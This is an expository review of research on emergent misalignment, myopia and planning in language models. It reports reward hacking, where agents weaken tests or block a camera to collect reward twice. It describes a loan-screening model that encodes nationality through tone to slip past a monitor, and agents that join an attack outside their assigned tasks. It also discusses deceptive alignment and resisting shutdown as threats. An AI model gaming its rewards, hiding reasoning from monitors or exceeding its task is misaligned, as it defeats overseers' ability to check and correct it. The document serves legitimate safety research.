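Training a model on one task can change its behavior on others, so the network does not keep each task in its own compartment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and does not warn the user. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did. In a control experiment, training on the same kind of code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

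According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears in several families of models and even with a single rank-1 adapter. This is about the smallest change one can make to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + u vᵀ

Such a change can only shift the matrix's output along one direction, u, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches v. Misalignment can therefore spread across subjects without a separate change for each one.

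In a follow-up study, Betley and colleagues described similar effects without harmful training data, which they called "weird generalization". After learning outdated names for birds, a model behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and named the electric telegraph as an important recent invention. Another model learned 90 harmless facts about Hitler, such as his taste for Wagner, none of which identified him by itself. It then took on Hitler's character and became misaligned more generally. This resembles how GPT-3.5 worked out from scattered distances that City 50337 was Paris, except that here the inference changed how the model behaved.

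One explanation is that training selects a character, or persona, for the model to play. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that researchers have found internal features for misaligned personas and can use them to steer the behaviour. It objects to explanations that treat models like people and argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. A model's activations on test questions before narrow training could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The training also shifted activations in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions.

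They also tried several training schedules to see whether a model could learn a narrow task equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, but found no strong example of this. A plausible reason is that nothing in the training data penalises misalignment outside the task. To write insecure code but remain helpful otherwise, the model needs to represent both the bad behaviour and the condition under which it applies. A general change in behaviour is simpler and fits the data just as well.

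This shows that the separate tasks share some structure, but that structure could be much simpler than a world model. Old bird names and telegraphs both appear in old books, so a single internal variable for the age of a text could produce much of the 19th-century behaviour without any understanding of history. A general direction for bad answers might similarly link insecure code to hostile remarks. The measurements may also exaggerate the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that scores change considerably with the judge and the threshold, and that they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

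However, simple damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should also have appeared when users asked for insecure code for a class. That request changed the meaning of the assistant's behaviour, so the model must have represented something about who was asking for the code and why, as well as programming patterns. This is stronger evidence for a model of authors and their intentions than for a model of the physical world.

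### How long the narrowing lasts

Strictly speaking, only a prompt narrows a model temporarily. A fine-tuned wrapper stays until someone changes the weights again, though a little training can undo it. Emergent misalignment often seems reversible too. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a model's alignment. This reversibility is a weakness when the wrapper is there for safety. Jain and colleagues warn that developers may remove such a wrapper by accident when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated task.

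Learning to combine known skills changes the model itself, and so does acquiring new knowledge through distillation or fine-tuning. The loss of predictive breadth after RLHF may also be a change to the model itself, because fine-tuning didn't repair it, although nobody has shown that it is permanent. Reinforcement learning on reasoning is harder to classify. Much of the change might be easy to reverse, since a few token choices account for most of the gain, but recovering the gain by borrowing tokens doesn't show that further training could remove the change. Researchers could test this by retraining such a model on ordinary text and checking whether its old variety returns faster than a new network could learn it.

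## Whether narrow focus is a kind of myopia

Prompts and post-training both narrow what a model does, and link 4 adds that this narrowness is a form of myopia. But a narrow task can still reward looking far ahead, as finishing a chess game does. One way to keep scope and horizon apart is to write down what a system works towards:

U = Σₖ γᵏ r(A, k)

Here A is the set of things that count, r(A, k) scores their state k steps from now, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Narrow scope means A is small, and a short horizon means γ is close to 0. An outcome ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one if γ is 0.9, and not at all if γ is 0. The size of A doesn't affect γ.

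Some apparent short-sightedness is narrow scope. A model that translates a letter about heart attack symptoms without adding a warning ignores an emergency that is happening now, so looking further ahead would not help. A base model is closer to the opposite case, because it continues text on any subject but its training scores one token at a time. Whether this makes it short-sighted depends on the kind of myopia in question.

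### Three kinds of myopia

The blog post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), most of which GPT-4 wrote under a human's direction, gives names to the three meanings of "myopia" mentioned earlier. Cognitive myopia is computing nothing about the future, prediction myopia is being optimised only for the next prediction, and consequence-blindness is choosing outputs without regard to their effects. (The post also calls the second kind value myopia, because the counterpart for an agent is placing no value on later rewards.)

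Alignment researchers became interested in myopia mainly as a protection against deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Such a system has to foresee the later opportunity, value it enough to give something up now, and choose its behaviour for its effects. Each kind of myopia would leave one of these requirements unmet. The same reasoning applies to gathering resources and resisting shutdown, which are useful mainly for what they make possible later.

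Each kind of myopia also has a drawback. A system that could not think ahead would be bad at many useful tasks. Value myopia may leave loopholes such as acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate because each predicts how the other will reason. Consequence-blindness rules out a model's own motive to seek power, but the model will still describe a grab for power if it is predicting what an ambitious politician would do next. On the post's account, the power is for the simulated politician and not for the model, but the output could still do harm if someone has connected the model to tools that carry it out.

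### What training on text rewards

Training on text does not encourage cognitive myopia. A network predicting a strong chess player's next move benefits from working out how the opponent could reply, even though the loss scores only the predicted move.

Prediction myopia fails for a less obvious reason, which is that attention lets later positions use earlier vectors. Let hₛ be a vector at position s and ℓₜ the loss at position t. The signal that training sends back to hₛ is then

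Σ ∂ℓₜ/∂hₛ, summed over all t ≥ s

The term for t = s improves the present prediction, and the other terms improve later ones. Training follows the sum, so it can favour a slightly worse prediction now if that improves several later ones. In the post's example, models reading a text that mentions the Eiffel Tower start retrieving facts such as its location when they process the name, although the next word is probably just "is". The example isn't conclusive, because the location may occasionally help predict the next word too.

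Commenters on the post noted that this trade-off arises only because a network has limited capacity. A network with unlimited capacity could prepare for later tokens without neglecting the current one.

Developers can enforce prediction myopia by deleting the terms for later positions during training. The post describes informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI company, that compared four ordinary transformers with four myopic ones, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The myopic models did only slightly worse at the smallest size, but their disadvantage grew with scale. The post gives no figures, but other researchers have carefully measured this disadvantage, called the myopia gap.

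Consequence-blindness is different because the training text is fixed in advance. The eleventh word in the file stays the same whatever probability the network assigns to the tenth word, so an output can't lower the loss by making later text easier to predict.

### A toy model with three parts

It may seem contradictory that training improves later predictions but never rewards an output for making later text easier. One commenter on the post showed how the two fit together with a small model that reads an input x and predicts first z₁ and then z₂:

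y = f(x)

ẑ₁ = g₁(y)

ẑ₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

The part f turns the input into an internal representation y, and g₁ and g₂ make the predictions. During training, g₂ receives the true z₁ from the data, not the model's prediction. Training adjusts g₁ to reduce the first loss, g₂ to reduce the second, and f to reduce both.

Suppose that x is 10 and the targets are the tenth and eleventh Fibonacci numbers, 55 and 89. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so computing 89 from 55 also requires the ninth number, 34. Suppose g₂ is too small to compute 34. In principle, g₁ could supply it in the last decimal places by outputting 55.0000000000034. Training will not produce this behavior, because g₂ never receives g₁'s output and the extra digits make that output less accurate. But f can include 34 in y, where g₂ can use it, even if this leaves less room for information that g₁ needs. So the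 internal representation can carry information for later predictions even though the output does not.

The same model shows why steering doesn't reduce the training loss. Suppose, in an invented example, that z₁ is 0 in half of the training examples and 1 in the other half, and that z₂ is always 0 after a 0 but equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a 1. An accurate model loses 1 bit on z₁ and an average of 0.5 bits on z₂. If g₁ instead gave a probability of 0.9 to 0, the value that makes z₂ predictable, the loss on z₁ would rise to 1.74 bits. The loss on z₂ would stay at 0.5 bits, because z₁ would still be 1 in half of the training examples.

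A real transformer uses the same weights to make the prediction at every position, so it has no separate g₁ and g₂, and its parts have less clearly separated functions. The argument against steering still holds because it depends only on the text being fixed.

### A translation and a stubborn bug

Translation is a narrow task that requires looking ahead. In German, "She has left the party" can become "Sie hat die Party verlassen" or "Sie ist von der Party weggegangen". The second word, "hat" or "ist", must match the participle at the end. To predict the second word well, a model needs some idea of how the clause will finish, so its focus on translation doesn't make it cognitively myopic.

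This kind of foresight is compatible with prediction myopia, because representing "verlassen" early already helps the model predict "hat". Ruling out prediction myopia would require finding computation that doesn't help with the second word and helps only with later ones. Consequence-blindness is a separate matter. Suppose human translators use the two versions equally often, but the version with "ist" is harder to finish without a mistake. A consequence-blind predictor would still give "hat" and "ist" equal probabilities, while training that rewards correct translations would favor "hat".

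A narrow task can still require planning. An agent whose only job is to find and fix one bug in a large program may add a line that records the value of a variable, run the program, and use the result to choose its next test. The added line does not fix the bug and is useful only because it informs a later step.

The best evidence on how long such tasks can be comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent should complete half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) had presented evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that would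 take weeks.

These figures measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long agents work on them. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. The steps in these tasks also depend on each other, which matters more for myopia. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could solve them in parallel. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

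Agents given a narrow task can still act outside it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that joined in an attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The table compares the two cases, assuming that the translator is a base model and that developers trained the coding agent with a reward for working repairs.

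| Property | Translation by a base model | Coding agent with a reward for repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | yes | yes |
| Cognitive myopia | no | no |
| Prediction or value myopia | no, training also improves later predictions | no, the reward comes at the end |
| Consequence-blindness | yes, as far as training incentives go | no |

An agent's behaviour does not always show which column it belongs in. A base model might also add a line that records a variable, only because programmers often do so at that point in a session. The difference should appear where the usual practice is useless. For example, if the agent cannot read the program's log, a predictor of human programmers would still tend to add the line, but training that rewards repairs would gradually remove the habit.

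### When outputs affect what comes later

The case for consequence-blindness assumes that a model's outputs don't influence the text it is scored on during training. This becomes doubtful when developers train on text written by language models. That text is still fixed within a single training run, so the model's outputs can't improve its score by changing it. But the model now has to predict the output of systems like itself, and it is unclear what the right prediction is.

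Suppose, as an extreme case, that developers scored a model on text it was going to write itself. It could get a perfect score by always writing 0 or always writing 1. The loss would reward any behavior that made the model's output predictable, whether or not the output was true. Real training data mixes human and machine text, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* leaves open how much this effect weakens consequence-blindness in practice.

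The post also reports that larger base models sometimes seem to notice that they are reading their own output, since generated text gradually drifts from what people write. One commenter doubted this and asked for a reproducible test, because training penalises a model for claiming to be a language model unless the training text contains such claims. Another commenter had seen the same thing but could not share the outputs, so the evidence remains anecdotal.

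Reinforcement learning over whole episodes removes the assumption altogether. In a simple version, the update to the weights for each token is proportional to

wₜ ∇ log P(tokenₜ | earlier text)

In next-token training, the token comes from existing text and the weight wₜ is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the token and wₜ is the reward for the whole episode, so the weight on an early token also depends on everything that follows it.

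If the model in the invented example chooses z₁ itself and is rewarded for guessing z₂ correctly, it is right 75% of the time when it chooses 0 and 1 equally often, and every time when it always chooses 0. Training therefore now pushes it towards 0, the choice that makes z₂ easier to predict. This fits the finding by Li, Shi and colleagues that models trained with RLHF are unusually good at predicting their own text.

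An agent's outputs can also affect its later behaviour without further training. *LCO* (2026) describes how a deployed agent's actions change its environment, and how what it observes there shapes its next action. Over such a run the agent may become more helpful by the user's standards but less safe, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. For example, an agent that rewrites a company's posts after seeing how many replies each one got could drift towards insults. This is consistent with consequence-blind training, because a model can learn from human text that people revise their work after feedback, and then do the same. But a lack of incentives in training does not guarantee how the model will behave in a feedback loop.

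### Making an agent short-sighted on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to build myopia into agents' training, which would be unnecessary if task focus alone made agents myopic. Their paper, *MONA*, addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses on hacks that need several steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

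As in the Bellman equation, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the action a in state s that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The immediate reward is rᴵ, and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action led to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only from steps that look sensible to the overseer. In a formal model of incentives, Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present opinion.

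In the first MONA experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded first for correct tests and then for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad programs passed. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The two methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in the horizon over which training added them up.

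In the second experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application as a summary meant to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only that summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did better than it could have without knowing the nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. When two applicants had identical finances, the Welsh one got a favourable summary and the English one got a summary full of doubts. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

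The experiment shows that rewarding the final decision can produce a hidden code between steps, but it does not show that the monitor's penalty taught the first model to hide its reasoning. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still used tone. They suspect that it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

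The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took final figures from the original team's released data. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. For MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

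The result depends on where the approval comes from. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also let a frozen copy of a model finish each episode and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model, and the hack returned even though the optimisation was still myopic. Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from a trained classifier. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so they had barely learned to do anything and are not a good test of whether such agents would cheat.

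MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the language experiments, a step is a complete response, so the model can still plan from one sentence to the next. In the programming task, it could write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the stored answers. The method also stops an agent from learning a brilliant long-term strategy if its overseer doesn't recognise the strategy's value. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems.

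Developers can vary an agent's range of tasks independently of its optimisation horizon. A MONA agent could handle a wide range of tasks with a short horizon, while the coding agent has one task and a long horizon. Treating narrow focus as a weaker version of what MONA does is therefore misleading.

### The case for keeping the word

Link 4 is more defensible if it refers to the end of the task instead of the next token. Suppose developers train an agent on many separate tasks, and nothing it does in one task affects its reward in another. The reward then gives it no incentive to influence anything after a task ends. For example, the reward for translating a letter doesn't depend on what the recipient does the following week. Pretraining on fixed text adds no such incentive. In this sense the agent is short-sighted about what happens after each task, however far ahead it plans within one.

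This provides part of the safety that alignment researchers hoped to get from myopia, because training has not directly rewarded the agent for gaining influence that lasts beyond its task. But the agent may still have reasons to gain influence during the task. Extra computing power, more passwords and not being shut down can all help with a long repair. The protection is weakest for the longest tasks, because an agent with weeks of work to do has more to gain from these than one with a sentence to translate.

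The lack of an incentive in training also doesn't determine how the trained model will behave. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that a myopic training goal can produce a model that isn't myopic, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a model that developers have given a character may pursue reward hacks its training never encouraged. Non-myopic behavior could also come from the human text a model learned from, which describes many people with long-term plans.

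This kind of myopia results from how developers separated the tasks during training, not from the narrow focus. It would apply equally if a user asked the same model to manage everything in their life. A prompt that narrows the subject does not change the incentives created by that training.

Researchers could test whether the boundary holds in practice by giving an agent a program to repair and the option of writing notes that would help only with a later, unrelated task. Writing the notes would take time the agent needs for the repair. An agent that is myopic about later tasks should not write them unless told to.

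## What measurements show about looking ahead

A model that retrieves the Eiffel Tower's location while reading its name may be preparing for later words, or it may be using the location to predict the next one. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls the first possibility pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs, and presents a way to tell them apart. In pre-caching, training has rewarded the model for computing something at one position because it helps at later ones, although it doesn't help the current prediction. Breadcrumbs are features that training rewarded for helping the current prediction and that later positions can also use. A probe can't distinguish between the two, because in both cases the vector contains information about what comes later.

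### Training without credit for later predictions

At each position, the gradient (which determines how training changes the weights) comes partly from the loss at that position and partly from the losses at later ones. Only the later losses can produce pre-caching. A text of 64 tokens has 2,016 pairs of a position and a later loss, but only 64 pairs of a position and its own loss. Wu and colleagues nevertheless found that the same-position part of the gradient was larger throughout the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters.

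Myopic training removes the part of each position's gradient that comes from later losses. A later position can still read earlier vectors through attention, but training treats those vectors as fixed. The later loss still adjusts the two matrices by which a later position multiplies an earlier vector to read it, because Wu and colleagues count them as part of the later position's computation. The key matrix helps decide how much attention the vector gets, and the value matrix decides what information it passes on. The model can therefore learn to use breadcrumbs, the information that earlier positions computed for their own predictions, but training doesn't push it to compute more at a position than that position's own prediction requires.

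The myopia gap is the extra loss from myopic training. If it is small, breadcrumbs are nearly enough. Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training ends with weights that are optimal for present predictions, given the vectors from the past. The proof assumes a convex loss, which is roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Real networks don't have a convex loss, so a measured gap may partly reflect how hard the myopic model is to train.

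### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues began with an artificial task that a small network can hardly do without pre-caching. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

When the switch is off, the network only has to copy the current number, but when it is on, the network has to add up the sines of the ten previous numbers. The sine of the current number is never useful at the current position, but a two-layer network does best to compute it there, in the first layer. The second layer at a later position then only has to add ten finished results, instead of working out ten sines at once.

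When p was 0.3, the ordinary network had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero. When p was 0.01, any given sine had a 90% chance of never being needed, but the ordinary network still learned to compute it and reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network. A linear probe could read the current number's sine after the first layer of the ordinary network. The probe couldn't have derived the sine from the number alone, because the two have almost no linear relationship here.

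The networks also differed on multiplication, a more familiar task. Trained on 10 million examples, a network of GPT-2's smallest size got 99% of its answers right when multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, while its myopic counterpart got 26%. Padding the numbers with extra zeros improved the ordinary network. It hurt the myopic one, whose accuracy on two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues think the ordinary network uses the positions of the meaningless zeros for parts of the calculation, which a myopic network has no reason to do. (The extra length probably also makes it harder to attend to the right digits.)

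These results show that ordinary training doesn't impose prediction myopia, but they don't establish how often pre-caching is worthwhile in human text, where predicting the next word may require most of the same information as predicting the words after it.

### The gap on ordinary text

To measure this, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of web text, each cut to 64 tokens.

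| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Almost no access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much. So breadcrumbs explain nearly everything that a GPT-2 of this size gains from its context. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where it could spend all its computation on the next token, but fell behind as the text got longer.

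A small gap shows that a model can predict nearly as well without pre-caching, but the ordinary model might still pre-cache, giving up a lot of accuracy on the next token and regaining it all on later ones. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained another network only to predict the next token, using the ordinary model's vectors for all earlier positions. This network could use anything the ordinary model had pre-cached without doing any pre-caching itself. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help with later ones.

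The gap in loss between ordinary and myopic training seems to grow with scale. Wu and colleagues compared the two on eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap increased with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models. The informal experiments at Conjecture had suggested the same trend.

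However, the Pythia models all started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training, because 10 million sequences of 64 tokens was too little data to train them from scratch. The myopic models could have kept some pre-caching from that earlier training, which would make the measured gap too small. Or the new training rule might have disrupted computations that mattered more in larger models, with too little data to replace them, and the gap's growth with model size would then be partly an artefact. Nobody has published the comparison that would settle this, using large myopic models trained from scratch. Even 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

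### Where a feature comes from

The myopia gap is a single number for a whole model. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask instead why training produces a particular feature at a particular position, even when that feature is useless for the next token. They take one vector in the network and sort every path by which a loss can influence the weights:

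total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part passes through the vector to the prediction at the same position, and the pre-cached part passes through it to later predictions. The shared part doesn't pass through the vector, but it still affects what the vector contains, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful somewhere else in the text, the network may compute it at this position too.

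A small example shows what pre-caching adds. A network reads ten random letters and then must produce the letter that most often came right after an A. A two-layer network can solve this by marking, at each position, whether the previous letter was an A, and then counting the marked letters. The marks don't help predict the next random letter. Ordinary networks got 99% of the first answers right and myopic ones 76%, because myopic training doesn't reward marks that only later positions use.

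Rofin and colleagues then turned to Othello, where they could identify exactly which parts of the board matter for the next token. They trained a smaller version of OthelloGPT, the network that learns the game from lists of moves, on about five million random games. At any point in a game, they called a square useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves. Linear probes decoded the useful squares better than the useless ones in every layer, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

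To find out why, they trained the network twice with the same starting weights and the same order of games. From the finished network of the first run, they extracted the direction that represents each square. During the second run, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the network towards that final representation. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in arbitrary units, where a positive number means that part of the gradient moved the network towards the representation.

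| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helps the network represent the useful squares but has no measurable effect on the useless ones, which explains why the network represents the useless ones less well. It represents them at all because of the other two parts. This fits the finding by Vafa and colleagues that Othello networks tend to treat different boards alike if the boards allow the same next moves. A disc that doesn't affect the next move gets a weaker training signal, so the network represents it less reliably.

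This result is awkward for anyone who believes that language models both contain world models and are myopic. A disc in a quiet corner is part of the board state even when it doesn't affect the next move, and the network learns about it partly because training rewards more than predicting that move. The same goes for the small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on hidden Markov processes, which represented belief states differently even when their next-token predictions were identical. If training rewarded only what each position needs for its own prediction, networks would probably lose some of this structure. So at least part of a network's world model exists because its training is not prediction-myopic.

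It is hard to say how large a part pre-caching plays. In the table, the shared gradient contributes more to the useless squares than the pre-cached gradient does, and much of that contribution would survive myopic training, because a square that is useless now is useful at other moments. But the shared gradient for one vector also includes the pre-caching that happens at all the other positions, so the table probably understates the overall effect of pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues also trained a myopic OthelloGPT, which represented the board much worse. This would be strong evidence, except that training was unstable and the network never played as well as the ordinary one. It is unclear whether the poor board representation caused the poor play or whether both resulted from poor learning in general. The attribution experiment also used only one training run and the 16 central squares.

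### Children's stories and a much larger gap

Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories that GPT-4 had written. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap was 0.76, compared with 0.12 for GPT-2.

Model size alone can't explain the difference. The story models had four layers and vectors of 128 numbers, while GPT-2 had twelve layers and vectors of 768. If the gap grows with scale, the story models should have had the smaller gap, but theirs was larger. Having fewer layers may widen the gap, however. A position in a twelve-layer network can use the raw words before it and compute most of what it needs in the remaining layers. A position in a four-layer network has fewer layers for this, so it depends more on results already computed at earlier positions.

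The training data may also matter. A children's story keeps returning to the same few characters and objects, so a model might benefit from preparing a summary of the story so far, whereas a short web passage may offer fewer chances to reuse one. This is a guess, because neither study trained the same model on both kinds of text.

The two studies also differed in training length, and perhaps in where they stopped the gradient. The story models trained for only 1,000 steps and GPT-2 for about 9,000. If a myopic model learns more slowly, stopping earlier makes it look worse. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the network has computed the keys and values of earlier positions, whereas Wu and colleagues stopped it before that computation. If the description is exact, the key and value matrices in the story models could no longer learn from later losses. Those models would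 then have been unable to pre-cache and also worse at picking up breadcrumbs, so the gap of 0.76 would measure more than pre-caching. The two numbers shouldn't be read as estimates of the same quantity.

What the story models lost is more informative than the size of the gap. Probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from myopic and ordinary models, and the direct gradient accounted for most of these features. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the original story, which the models had to infer because they saw only 64-token extracts. In the middle layers of the ordinary models, the pre-cached gradient contributed more to this feature than the direct one did. Grammar helps predict the next word almost everywhere, so it needs no foresight. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching but simple syntax doesn't.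 Their evidence supports the claim about syntax well, but they measured coherence only through the loss, which can rise for other reasons.

### Pre-caching without predicting the future

It would be natural to assume that pre-cached features are the ones that reveal upcoming words. Rofin and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They couldn't retrain it, so they took about 14,600 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.) They removed each feature at one position and compared the effects on the model's predictions:

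Q = total change in the later predictions / change in the next prediction

A feature with a high Q works mostly through later positions. Many features at both extremes involved code or formal structure. One with a very high Q responded to class and method definitions, and one with a low Q responded to the word "An". A program's structure often matters only much later in the text, so it makes sense that pre-caching would be useful there.

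Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map on Gemma's activations to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead, and checked which features the map relied on. Features with a high Q contributed less than features with a low Q. This means that upcoming tokens can be read from the activations mostly because of features that also help predict the next token. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

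It is good evidence about that kind of look-ahead, but it doesn't show that pre-cached features are unimportant. Knowing that the current token is inside a method definition helps predict many later tokens without identifying any one of them, so a map trained to predict specific tokens might ignore that information. Q also measures how the finished model uses a feature, so it can't show which gradient created the feature. The result does mean that decoding future tokens from a model's activations is poor evidence against prediction myopia. Such decoding does show that the model isn't cognitively myopic, at least in the weak sense that its activations contain information about what comes later.

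### Deciding on a rhyme in advance

To count as planning, information about a later word has to influence the words that lead up to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example, from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave Claude a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and asked for a second line that rhymed. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. That line normally ended "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, so Claude wasn't just choosing a rhyming word at the end of the line.

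Other models often do without such a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and it did so better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations to test whether the models used this information, and only Gemma 3 27B did. In that model, the rhyme information moves from the last word of the first line to the line break about 30 layers in, and five attention heads account for roughly 90% of the transfer. Every other model still attended to the last word of the first line while it wrote the second. A model that can attend to earlier words at any point has less need to plan than a person who has to keep the rhyme in mind.

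This contrasts with *What's the plan?* (2026), which reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In all the models, adding a vector that represents a different rhyme changed both the final rhyme and the words leading to it. Both results can be right, because a model may respond to a strong signal added to its activations without relying on the weaker signal normally there. The steering experiments show that these models can follow a plan, but replacing activations is a better test of whether they do so on their own.

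*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead in couplets. They did better on a simpler task. A model about to write "accountant" must first write "an", and in the more capable models a feature for "accountant" caused the model to choose "an" over "a". This ability increased with scale, as the myopia gap did in the Pythia models.

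### Planning and improvising in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test that works for any text. They count a model as planning for a later token if one of its features meets two conditions. First, the token must be among those whose scores the feature raises most. Second, when the researchers suppress the feature and let the model continue writing, the planned token must disappear, and both the next token and at least one token in between must change. If a feature meets the first condition but only matters just before the model writes the token, they call this improvisation.

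In the same test, Gemma 2 2B finished the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features met both of the test's conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model rhymed by improvising.

They also looked at 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma could solve. One task was to sort pairs by their second element. After the name of the list, the model had to choose between a closing bracket, which would end the instruction, and a comma, which would introduce the rule for sorting. It chose the comma. Features for "1" were already active at that point. Python uses this number for the second element, and the model would write it eight tokens later. With these features suppressed, the model closed the bracket and the program failed its test.

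Nainani and colleagues could classify only 24 of the 60 tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In many of the others, the later token was already in the prompt, or suppressing a feature produced nonsense. The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If planning made no difference, the chance of all six failures falling among the planning tasks would be about 1 in 80. But planning tasks may be harder in general, and the comparison favoured the tuned model because only tasks it had solved were selected.

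The base model did plan, but less well. When a formula should have contained n + 2, the model had features for both the correct "2" and a wrong minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature made it write the correct one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines plans rather than creating them. If so, training on fixed text is enough to produce a model that plans.

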